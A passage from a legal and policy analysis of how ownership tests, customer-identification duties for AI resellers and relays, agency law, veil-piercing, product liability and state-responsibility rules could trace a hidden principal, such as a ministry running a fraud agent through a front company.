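In a chain where each company is 51 percent owned by the one above it, adding layers soon reduces the owner's economic interest to very little, but every company in the chain stays blocked. OFAC also adds up the holdings of different blocked parties, so a company is blocked if two of them own 25 percent each, even if they have no connection to each other.

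OFAC's 50 percent rule considers only ownership, so a company run by a blocked person with a 49 percent stake is not automatically blocked. OFAC warns Americans to be careful with such companies and can add them to its sanctions list by name, but only after someone notices them.

An American AI vendor must follow this rule like any other American business, and it can face civil penalties even if it did not know who owned its customer. If the ministry in the invented chain were on OFAC's list, its trading company would be blocked from the day the ministry bought it. If nominees held the shares, however, the vendor would find no blocked owner in the ownership records. And because the trading company buys its access through a reseller, the vendor may not know that the company exists.

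### Ownership limits on access to AI

Anthropic adopted its own ownership test in September 2025. Its terms already prohibited use in certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies had continued to get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from these countries through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in these countries.

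Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer and wherever its subsidiary is. It also worries that subsidiaries could use Claude to train competing models. The change added an ownership test to an existing ban on use in China, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

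Anthropic's 50 percent test misses some companies with Chinese owners. OFAC's rule covers a company that is exactly half owned, but Anthropic's requires more than half, so it would not bar an equal joint venture between a Chinese and a Singaporean company. The test also counts only owners that are companies. Read literally, it would not cover a Singaporean company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen or ministry. Anthropic could still refuse both under its broader wording about control, which sets no percentage.

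A larger problem is that Anthropic cannot compel anyone to reveal their ownership. It can ask the customer, search whatever registers are open, and look for clues in how the account is used. No public register lists the owners of a Delaware company. A front company can lie when asked, and a relay's customers are never asked. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using a shell company with undisclosed owners, which is the kind of customer this test is least able to detect.

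The US Commerce Department has tried to apply a test similar to OFAC's to exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive sensitive American goods, software and technology, including advanced chips. A listed company could often avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary with a different name. The affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies.

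The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce between the United States and China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the extension as part of the same truce. Companies have little reason to build expensive ownership checks around a rule that a government can trade away in negotiations.

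While the affiliates rule was suspended, BIS introduced another ownership test for computing power. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on shipping chips.

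This rule could affect a principal who avoids AI vendors by running an open-weight model on rented computers. Looking for the ultimate parent also avoids having to calculate ownership percentages, because even a long chain of subsidiaries has a company at the top. But a front company owned by nominees has no parent company on paper. A small operation also may not need "significant" computing power, since a fraudster's agent that writes emails needs far less than a company training a model.

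### How easy it is to buy an untraceable company

All these tests work only if somebody asks who the owner is and gets a true answer. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran an experiment, *Global Shell Games*, to see whether firms ask, and first published the results in 2012. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 law firms and company formation firms in 182 countries. International standards already required such firms to identify their customers properly.

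The researchers varied the emails at random to learn what made firms more careful. Some came from an apparently low-risk customer in a small, wealthy country. Others came from someone whose nationality and work suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

In 48 percent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them less likely to.

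These are percentages of replies, and many firms never answered, some of which may have been refusing a suspicious customer. The researchers also stopped before buying any companies, so a firm that asked for nothing in its first email might have asked for a passport later. The headline figures therefore probably overstate how many firms would have completed the sale.

But a principal needs only one careless company formation firm, so an honest majority offers less protection than it seems to. If firms ask for no documents in 22 percent of replies, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of ten replies includes no request for documents is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92 percent. Even if the true rate were only 5 percent, the chance would be about 40 percent.

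In 2022 Britain created a register for overseas companies that own British property, with penalties for failing to name their beneficial owners. Arun Advani, Cesar Poux and colleagues compared the register with land records in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) and found that essential information about the owners was missing or not public for about 71 percent of the roughly 152,000 properties that such companies held.

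Most of these gaps arose without companies breaking the law. Many owners held their property through trusts, whose details the register did not publish, though the authorities could see more than the public. This supports the case for closing legal loopholes before raising penalties. The study provides less evidence about front companies that file a complete but false entry, because such an entry would have looked like successful disclosure.

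Neither study measured how often a register leads investigators to a hidden state. Both concern missing names, which a willing strawman would have supplied.

### Control without ownership

Instead of owning the trading company, the ministry could pay a real consulting firm, whose founders own every share, to run the agent. The firm would truthfully name its founders in every register, and the ministry's ownership percentage under OFAC's and Anthropic's rules would correctly be zero. The CIA had a similar arrangement with the real American companies that gave its officers cover jobs.

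FATF's control test might reach the ministry if the ministry provided most of the firm's income and decided how the firm was run. But a large customer is not normally a controller, and many honest businesses depend on one client. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to see the firm's contracts and messages, which a register does not contain. A careful ministry would also keep its real instructions out of those records by signing an ordinary contract for "market research" and giving the instructions by telephone.

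Someone can also control an owner personally by paying them. FATF describes people in financial hardship who take money to sign for bogus companies, often without a written contract, and who may later be coerced into doing more. On paper, such a person holds the shares, the votes and the right to dismiss the directors. But someone who threatens the owner's family can decide how the owner uses those rights without acquiring any of them.

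FATF accepts that informal control is harder to detect and will matter less in the routine work of a register. This approach is sensible for money laundering, where the criminal usually wants the company's assets eventually and has to keep some claim to them. But the hidden principal of an AI agent may want only the agent's work. A company that exists to hold an account and send emails can be almost worthless, so the principal loses little by letting somebody else own it.

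Splitting a company's ownership and management between countries makes its real owner harder to discover. FATF gives the example of a company based in one country, formed by a firm in a second, with a nominee director from a third and a corporate owner from a fourth. Each country's register might accurately record only one part of the arrangement, so an investigator would need help from all four.

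FATF's definition of a beneficial owner also includes the person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted", whether or not that person owns or controls a company. A bank that applied this to a payment from the consulting firm would have to ask whom the firm was acting for, as well as who owned it. An AI vendor or reseller could usefully ask the same question, since the firm could be buying access to the model for the ministry even if the ministry appeared on no share register.

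## Duties on intermediaries to check and name their customers

The law requires banks to ask whom a customer is acting for, but AI vendors and resellers mostly decide for themselves how much to ask. A customer identification duty would take that decision away from them. The simplest version requires sellers of access to verify the customer's identity and keep a record. Stronger versions also require them to pass the identity on, or to refuse anyone they cannot identify.

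Such duties already apply to bank transfers, online marketplaces and lobbying for foreign governments.

### The travel rule for payments

Under the travel rule, the sender's details accompany the money. Suppose someone in the United States wires $5,000 to a supplier in France:

1. The sender's bank checked their identity when they opened the account. It puts their name, address and account number in the payment message, along with the recipient's details. American law requires this for transfers of $3,000 or more.
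2. Any bank in between passes the details on.
3. The recipient's bank looks for missing details and compares the names with sanctions lists. It can ask questions, hold the payment or reject it.
4. The banks keep their records for five years.

The recipient's bank therefore learns the sender's name without asking each bank along the way. But it learns only the name on the account, which may be a strawman's.

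FATF extended the rule in 2019 to companies that transfer cryptocurrency. People can also keep cryptocurrency in a wallet on their own computer, where no company holds their details. If a customer sends more than €1,000 to such a wallet, the European Union requires the company handling the transfer to assess whether the customer controls the wallet.

### Traders in online marketplaces

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces where consumers buy from independent traders to identify each trader before it can sell anything. The marketplace must obtain the trader's name, contact details, payment account and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. A registered business must also give its trade register number, and every trader must promise to sell only products that comply with EU law.

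The marketplace must then make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete, for example by looking the company up in a free official database. If something seems wrong, it asks for a correction and suspends a trader who does not provide one. Shoppers can see the trader's name, contact details and register number. The marketplace keeps the identity document and bank details private unless the law requires disclosure, and deletes its records six months after the trader leaves.

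A company with as little substance as Brewster Jennings might fail this check, but the trading company in the invented chain would probably pass. Article 30 does not require checks on who owns a trader or whose instructions it follows.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), an American law from 1938, puts the duty on the intermediary instead of on a company that deals with it. Someone who agrees to do political or public relations work in the United States at a foreign principal's request must register with the Justice Department within ten days. The law calls this person an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The registration names the principal and describes the work and the payments, and anyone can read it online. Registrants must update it every six months and label the material they distribute for the principal.

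FARA also applies when the instructions come through a person or company that a foreign principal controls or largely funds. If the ministry's trading company hired an American public relations firm, the firm might have to register even though its contract named only the trading company.

People who intend to deceive the government don't register under FARA. The law is more useful after investigators find them, because prosecutors can charge a wilful failure to register, which carries up to five years in prison, without proving that the work did any harm. In February 2025 the US Attorney General told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Running a front company for a foreign ministry could still fit that description.

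### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The most detailed American plan for computing services was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not have recorded their customers' identities, so investigators had trouble identifying the hackers even with a court order.

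The proposal would have made every American cloud company run a customer identification programme. The company would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the IP addresses the customer used. It would then verify the identities of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, whom it would identify by a 25 percent ownership test and a control test. The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

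American resellers would have had the same duties, though they could have adopted the programme of the company they bought from. American cloud companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers run programmes. This was the proposal's most useful feature for attribution, because it would have extended the checks to those resellers' customers. The Commerce Department could also have restricted accounts for a foreign reseller, or a whole country, with a record of selling to hackers.

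Companies did not have to verify American customers, so a Delaware company that named an American strawman as its owner would have looked like a domestic customer and escaped verification.

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. A ministry that rented servers to run an open-weight model would have counted as a customer. Someone who only sent prompts to Claude or GPT probably would not have, because the vendor chooses the software.

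In an earlier round of comments, some people had predicted that skilled hackers would evade any identity check. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a provider ignored which companies have access to customer information. This is a problem when one company owns the servers and another deals with the customer.

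The comment period for the proposal closed on 29 April 2024. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation.

### American bills and rules in 2026

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced a bill in June 2026 that would revive part of the plan. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. If an entity associated with certain foreign governments or companies is using the service, the cloud company would have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The bill does not mention resellers, so the Commerce Department would have to decide in the detailed rules whether to cover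 them.

The sponsors also want to change what a company may tell the government about customers it suspects. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, companies generally cannot give the government customer records now, even when they believe a foreign adversary is using their service. A duty to keep records is less useful if a company that notices suspicious activity cannot report it.

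In January 2026 the House passed a different bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people who use American technology over the internet. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It had not become law by November, when the Commerce Department issued its own rule on remote access to chips.

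That rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres and chip exporters to examine their customers' direct and indirect owners.

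The licence requirement starts at a high level of use, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Licences for selling chips to China contain a similar duty. Buyers must document the users further down the chain, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that it is very hard to verify what anyone inside China intends to do with the chips. These rules all concern computing power, and none of them requires a vendor to check who is buying a model's answers.

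### What vendors check

Vendors have introduced some checks of their own. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before giving them access to some of its most advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so one strawman could verify about four organisations a year. Anthropic introduced identity checks a year later, which also require a live selfie from some users.

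Both checks make opening accounts in bulk more expensive. But they identify only whoever opens the account, and a relay can serve many customers through each account that passes.

Congress is also considering the GUARD Act, a bill that would require age checks for chatbots. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* explains that ticking a box or typing a date of birth would not be enough. But a company can confirm that someone is an adult without keeping their name, so the checks would do little to identify who is directing an agent.

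### Penalties for resellers

Feldman, writing with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao in November 2026, argues that the American government already has the tools to go after resellers of AI access. An article in Just Security recommends two such tools against Chinese companies that copy American models: the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and a new sanctions order.

Sanctions would probably hurt a relay more than the Entity List would. A relay that opens accounts in false names does not need an export licence to send prompts, but sanctions would forbid Americans to sell it servers or process its payments.

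The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), introduced by two Republicans and two Democrats in August, would target some relays. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign person or company that knowingly provides accounts to get around a vendor's location restrictions. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify such providers that have links to countries such as China and Russia or that copy American models themselves. The president would then have to freeze any of their property that Americans hold. Relays that helped copy models would also go on the Entity List.

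At present, the bans on using Claude or ChatGPT in China come from the vendors' terms of service. The BLADE Act would attach government penalties to evading those terms, but it has three gaps that matter for hidden principals:

- It covers only foreign persons and counts any company formed in the United States as American. A relay run through a Delaware company would fall outside the definition, though a freeze on its foreign owner might extend to it if investigators identified that owner.
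- It covers only evasion of location restrictions. A relay that hid a fraudster in a country where the vendor does business would not be breaking one.
- It does not require vendors to verify anybody. They could share information about relays with the Commerce Department, but only if they wished to.

The bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)*. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* shows that a House committee approved a bill on the same subject in April.

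Listing relays one at a time may also be too slow, since they use thousands of servers and an operator can reopen under another name. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that has studied how spyware companies change their corporate structures, warns that controls built around named companies already lag behind the AI market. It wants policy to cover subsidiaries and resellers as well.

China has more direct power over relay operators in its territory, but Qian found that it seldom punishes small ones for ignoring its registration rules. Its security ministry's June 2026 warning was about leaked data, so stricter enforcement would not necessarily help an American vendor identify anyone.

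The Chinese authorities could probably identify many relay customers already, because WeChat and Alipay verify the identities of people who pay through them. But these names are in Chinese payment records, which the vendor and most foreign police cannot obtain.

### Following the records in the invented chain

Suppose police have traced the fraudulent emails to a session on the reseller's account. If the law makes only the vendor check its customers, the vendor can give police the reseller's registration, directors and payment details, and the search ends with the reseller.

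Now suppose the law also makes every reseller verify its own customers and hand over the record on a lawful request. The search could continue:

1. The police give the reseller the time of the session and ask which customer sent the requests.
2. The reseller finds them in its log and matches them to the trading company.
3. It hands over the company's registration, the nominee director's passport, the internet addresses used and the source of payment.
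4. The police take the payment details to the company's bank and ask who funded it.

For the second step, the rule has to make resellers either keep a log that links requests to customers or include a customer code with each request they send to the vendor, as with OpenAI's safety identifiers. These records don't need to include the text of the prompts. Without them, a reseller with 500 customers could verify all of them and still not know which one sent a particular request.

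The records lead the police to the trading company, though they do not name the ministry. The police can then question the company's staff, who typed the agent's instructions and must have received them from someone.

A duty modelled on the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) would also require the trading company to declare whether it is buying access for anyone else. An honest consulting firm would name its client, while the ministry's company would lie. But prosecutors could later charge whoever signed the false declaration, and that person might then choose to reveal the ministry's role.

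| Duty | What the police could learn | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor checks its own customers | The reseller's name | At the reseller |
| Every reseller checks its customers and keeps logs | The trading company, its director and its source of payment | At the company, or sooner if a reseller fails to comply |
| Customers' details accompany each request | The trading company's name, already in the vendor's records | At the company, unless a reseller sends a false name |
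| Customers declare whom they act for | The ministry's name, if the staff tell the truth | At a false declaration |

Real chains can be longer. If access passes through four businesses, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding an accurate record and handing it over, the police will reach the final customer about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If each business's chance is 70 percent, that falls to 24 percent. When the businesses are in different countries, the police may also have to send a separate request to each government, and every delay gives someone time to delete records. Six months of storage, as in the EU's marketplace rule, would often be too short for a fraud that the victim discovers late.

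If each request carried the customer's details, as a bank transfer carries the sender's name, this series of court orders would be unnecessary. The vendor could also reject requests that arrived without the details, whereas a missing record at a reseller might go unnoticed until the police asked for it. Honest resellers could reasonably object that they would be giving their customer lists to a vendor that could sell to those customers directly. Sending a coded reference instead of the details would protect the lists, but the police would again need the reseller to learn the customer's name.

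All of these duties work best on resellers that admit to being resellers. A relay poses as thousands of ordinary customers and already breaks the vendor's terms, so it would probably ignore a verification duty too. Under the 2024 proposal, the company at the top would be responsible for its resellers' checks. A vendor with that responsibility would have more reason to look for accounts that many people seem to be using, and close those whose holders could not explain who was using them.

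### Small firms and people without documents

Identity checks cost a small reseller proportionately more than a large vendor. The European Union exempts most marketplaces with fewer than 50 staff from Article 30, but a similar exemption for AI resellers would defeat the purpose of the checks, because individuals run many of the relays.

Exempting small purchases would not work much better. A $3,000 threshold, like the one in the American travel rule, would miss most relay sales because relay access is cheap. A threshold based on use would encourage customers to spread their requests over many accounts, as Moonshot allegedly did. Letting small resellers share a larger company's checks, as the 2024 proposal did, seems better because it lowers their costs without exempting anyone.

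Strict document checks would also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but could be in danger if their government learned what they asked an AI model. Vendors could reduce this harm by keeping ordinary chatbots open to unverified users and asking for documents only from those who want to run agents at scale or resell access. Some fraudsters would keep their use low enough to avoid the check, but they would have to work more slowly or manage more accounts.

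### Leaked documents

Each company that copies passports becomes a target for thieves. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to prove their age. Criminals could use stolen documents to open accounts in innocent people's names, so a badly designed duty could give relays the identities they need.

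The danger is greatest with relay operators. Some reportedly sell their customers' prompts already, and if a law required them to collect passports, they could sell those details too. A bank or specialist verification company could instead check the passport and give the reseller only a reference number. The police would then need two records to identify someone, much as they do in China's split-knowledge system, but anyone who stole the reseller's data would get no passports.

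### Rented identities and private models

Strawmen can still pass these checks with genuine documents, but comparing the customer's identity with the source of payment would catch some of them. If a student in Kenya opens an account and a company in another country pays for it, the vendor has reason to ask why.

Cryptocurrency makes this comparison harder. Chainalysis found that relays that accept it mostly take stablecoins, which are designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. The payment may still be traceable, because the customer may have bought the coins from an exchange that checked their identity. But a reseller that sees only a wallet address would need help from the exchange or a tracing company to identify the payer.

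Strict checks could also drive customers to sellers outside the rules. Some commenters on the American cloud plan warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign companies. Other customers could switch to open-weight models. A duty on cloud companies would still cover customers who ran those models on rented cloud computers, unless its threshold were as high as the one for chips.

Some principals would hire a strawman to go through the checks because they wanted a closed model or had nobody to run a private one. A ministry with its own hardware and staff would avoid the checks by running a private model. It would still depend on chip sellers, mail providers and banks, and banks already have to check their customers.

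## When the law holds a hidden principal responsible

Even if a bank record or a former employee connects the ministry in the invented chain to the trading company, the victim still needs a legal rule that makes the ministry responsible for what the company's AI agent did. Private law has several such rules, and international law has its own rules for states, which usually require much more proof.

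### Undisclosed principals

In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought thousands of acres near Orlando through companies with unfamiliar names, because sellers would have raised their prices for Disney. Agency law has long covered secret buyers, whom it calls undisclosed principals if the seller does not know that the person signing the contract is acting for someone else.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by an organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors. Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal who authorised a contract is a party to it unless the contract excludes the principal. The other side can sue the principal once it learns who that is. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that it can also sue the representative who signed, because it thought it was dealing with that person. A judgment against one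 does not release the other until the judgment is paid.

If the trading company bought model access on the ministry's behalf and under its control, the ministry would be a party to the contract with the reseller. The reseller could demand that the ministry pay any unpaid bill. Normally the ministry could enforce the contract too. But if the company falsely said it was buying for itself, knowing that the reseller would have refused the ministry, the reseller could cancel the contract.

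The fraud victim's claim does not depend on a contract. A principal is liable for a wrong that its representative commits with its authority, so a ministry that authorised the fraud would be liable along with the company.

These rules apply only after somebody has proved that the ministry was the principal. They may help produce that proof, because a strawman who signs for a secret principal is personally liable on the contract and so has a reason to name the principal, who would then share the liability.

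### Why an AI agent fits only by analogy

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent, so it does not qualify as an agent under this definition. The Restatement's official comments treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly.

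In the invented chain, the trading company is therefore the ministry's legal representative, and the AI agent is the company's tool. The law of undisclosed principals applies directly to the ministry and the company, but only by analogy to the software. The analogy may still help when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a business tells its AI agent to buy one laptop and the agent orders forty. A court could ask, as it would about an employee, whether the seller could reasonably believe that the business had authorised the order.

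A Canadian tribunal considered a simpler case in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the tribunal did not need a theory of AI agency.

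### Concealment and evasion

A court will normally treat the trading company's debts as the company's own, even when it knows who owns the company. This separation lets people invest in a business without risking everything they have. Lawyers call the exception to this rule "piercing the corporate veil", and the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v. Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013) explains how narrow it is in English law.

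The case began with a divorce in which a judge ordered Michael Prest, who ran a group of oil companies, to pay Yasmin Prest £17.5 million. Two of the companies owned seven houses and flats in Britain, and the judge ordered that the properties be transferred to her as part of the payment. Michael Prest denied owning the companies and would not say who did. One company's directors included a woman on the Caribbean island of Nevis who appears to have been the couple's cleaner.

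Lord Sumption's leading judgment separated two situations that earlier judges had often confused. In concealment, a company hides who is really acting, and the court can find out who it is without disregarding the company's separate existence. In evasion, someone who already has a legal duty uses a company to escape it. The court may pierce the veil only in cases of evasion, and only far enough to remove the advantage gained.

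Two older cases show the difference:

- Mr Horne had promised not to compete with his former employer, and then set up a competing business through a company named after his wife. The court looked past the company to establish that Horne was running the business, which was concealment. It also issued an order against the company, which had made no such promise. Lord Sumption classed that order as a response to evasion.
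- Mr Lipman agreed to sell a house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled so that the buyers could not have it. The court ordered both Lipman and the company to hand it over.

Michael Prest's companies had acquired the properties long before his marriage broke down, and there was no evidence that he had arranged this to escape a duty to his wife, Yasmin. So the court refused to pierce the veil, but she won because the court concluded that the companies held the properties on trust for him.

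The court based that conclusion partly on the companies' refusal to cooperate. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), the judges inferred that the companies had refused in order to protect the properties, which suggested that proper disclosure would have shown that the husband really owned them.

Lord Sumption's distinction is a useful guide to what a victim must prove, but it may not cover every case. Lady Hale, another of the seven judges, doubted that every case fits neatly into one category or the other, and the lawyers had not argued the point.

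In the invented chain, the victim would rely mainly on concealment. If the evidence shows that the ministry ordered the fraud, the ministry is liable for its own part in it, and the victim does not need to pierce the corporate veil. Evasion would matter if the ministry had used the trading company to escape a duty it already had. For example, a court might have ordered the ministry to stop using a vendor's models, and the ministry might then have resumed using them through the company.

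Neither principle makes an owner pay merely because the company cannot. If the company's AI agent carelessly deleted a customer's files without any involvement by the ministry, only the company would be liable under English law. Lord Sumption wrote that limiting an owner's liability in this way is "what incorporation is all about".

A fraud victim also could not count on a court to draw inferences as readily as it did for Yasmin Prest. Lord Sumption said that an inference must have some reasonable basis in the evidence or the probabilities, and that divorce cases have special features, including a public interest in supporting the wife. A nominee director who knows nothing also has an innocent reason for not answering questions.

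### California's ban on blaming the AI

A principal who cannot deny running an AI agent may blame the software instead. California limited this excuse with AB 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). Under the text now in force, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

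The law removes one defence but doesn't make anybody automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant may argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, opposed it.

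If the victim sued the trading company in California, the company could not avoid liability by saying that its AI agent had acted on its own in committing the fraud. It could argue that somebody else had given the instructions, but proving this might require it to identify the ministry. The law therefore gives an innocent intermediary a reason to reveal the principal, though a loyal front company would presumably rather lose the case than do so.

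It is less clear whether AB 316 covers a reseller that only forwards requests. Such a reseller did not develop or modify the model, and it could argue that only its customers used it.

### The EU's one-month deadline

Under Article 8(3) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a seller can become liable for a product defect it did not cause if it fails to say who is responsible. The directive covers software, including software that customers use over the internet, according to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*. AI system providers count as manufacturers.

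Suppose a family buys an AI agent to organise its photographs, and a defect makes the agent delete them all. The seller will not say whose product it is. The family could then proceed as follows:

1. It looks for the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, it looks for an importer or another representative inside it.
2. If it cannot identify a responsible business in the EU, it asks the seller to name one, or to name whoever supplied the seller.
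3. The seller has one month to answer.
4. If the seller does not name anybody, the family can claim compensation from the seller. It must still show that the agent was defective and caused the loss, though the court may presume some of this.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, as the original text did. The old directive covers products placed on the market before 9 December, so the original wording left products launched on that day under neither set of rules. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

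The directive also makes it harder to escape a claim by waiting. A victim has three years to sue, and the period does not begin until the victim knows, or should know, which business can be held liable. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if the responsible business has stayed hidden.

These rules could be quite effective against a hidden developer. A company that puts its name on somebody else's model counts as the manufacturer, so it cannot avoid a claim by revealing that another company trained the model. A reseller that first brings a foreign vendor's model to the EU may count as the importer, which is liable without a one-month warning. Online marketplaces can also be liable if they fail to name a responsible business promptly. According to Bird & Bird's *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024*, this applies only when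 an average consumer would think the product came from the marketplace or from a trader under its control.

### Could the deadline apply to resellers' customers?

A reseller can satisfy Article 8(3) by naming the business that supplied the model. The directive does not require it to name the customer who used the model to hurt somebody. In the invented chain, the reseller could comply by naming the vendor, without mentioning the trading company.

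The victim in the chain would face other obstacles too. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so stolen savings probably do not qualify. An AI agent that does what a fraudster tells it to is also not necessarily defective, although the victim could argue that a safe model would have refused.

A legislature could write a similar rule for customers. If someone with a plausible claim asked which customer sent certain requests, the reseller would have to answer within a month or become liable for the harm those requests caused. The vendor would first have to connect the victim's evidence to a session, since the victim cannot see the reseller's account.

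The deadline would mainly encourage resellers to keep records. Suppose one customer in 10,000 causes a loss of €50,000. A reseller with no records of who sent what would face an expected cost of €5 per customer. If it could keep adequate records for €1 per customer, it would save money, and an insurer might insist on it.

In the invented chain, such a reseller would name the trading company and owe nothing. The victim would learn which company to sue, but not who owned it. The rule could also require the company to name whoever it was acting for, with the same penalty for silence. That penalty would affect an honest consulting firm, which has assets to lose. The ministry's company may have almost none, and it could pay a judgment with the ministry's money or close.

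Relays present a similar problem. Most of the relays that Zhang and colleagues traced were run anonymously, so a victim could win a case against one and still have nobody to collect from. The rule would work better if the vendor became liable whenever a reseller could not be made to pay. That would be harsh on a vendor that had taken reasonable care, and vendors might refuse to deal with small resellers at all.

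A month also gives a reseller little time to investigate before naming somebody. A reseller worried about liability might name the account holder whose records matched, even if an attacker had stolen the account's access key, and the injured party would then sue someone who was also a victim. To prevent this, the law would need to let resellers report signs of theft without losing their protection, and to treat the name they give as a lead instead of proof.

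### Suing a foreign ministry

A victim who has proved that a ministry ordered a fraud may still be unable to sue the ministry, because courts generally give foreign states immunity. There are exceptions for commercial dealings and some injuries.

American courts also presume that a state-owned company is separate from the state. In a 1983 case about a Cuban bank, the US Supreme Court held that a court may disregard the separation to prevent fraud or injustice, or if the state controls the company so extensively that the company acts as its representative. A company that existed only to carry out the ministry's orders would be a good candidate for this exception.

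Immunity would be harder to overcome. An Ethiopian-born American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware and recording his calls. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017. It held that the relevant exception to immunity covers only wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, and Ethiopia had at least planned this one abroad. A foreign ministry whose AI agent emailed an American victim could make the same argument. The reseller with an unpaid bill might do better, because buying computer services is a commercial activity.

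### Four ways to attribute an act to a state

The victim's government can take up the matter under international law. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) is the standard account of when a state is responsible. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. Four of the articles matter most here.

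**Article 4** attributes the acts of a state's organs, including its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, to the state. If a ministry official typed the AI agent's instructions, the state would be responsible for what the official did with the agent, and nobody would need to prove that the state controlled a company.

**Article 5** covers private bodies that the law authorises to exercise governmental powers, such as a security firm that guards prisoners, but only when they are using those powers. The trading company has no such authority, and giving it any would undermine the pretence that it is private.

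**Article 8** covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, so a state that gave an instruction is responsible even if it did not supervise how people carried it out. This article is the most likely to apply to the trading company.

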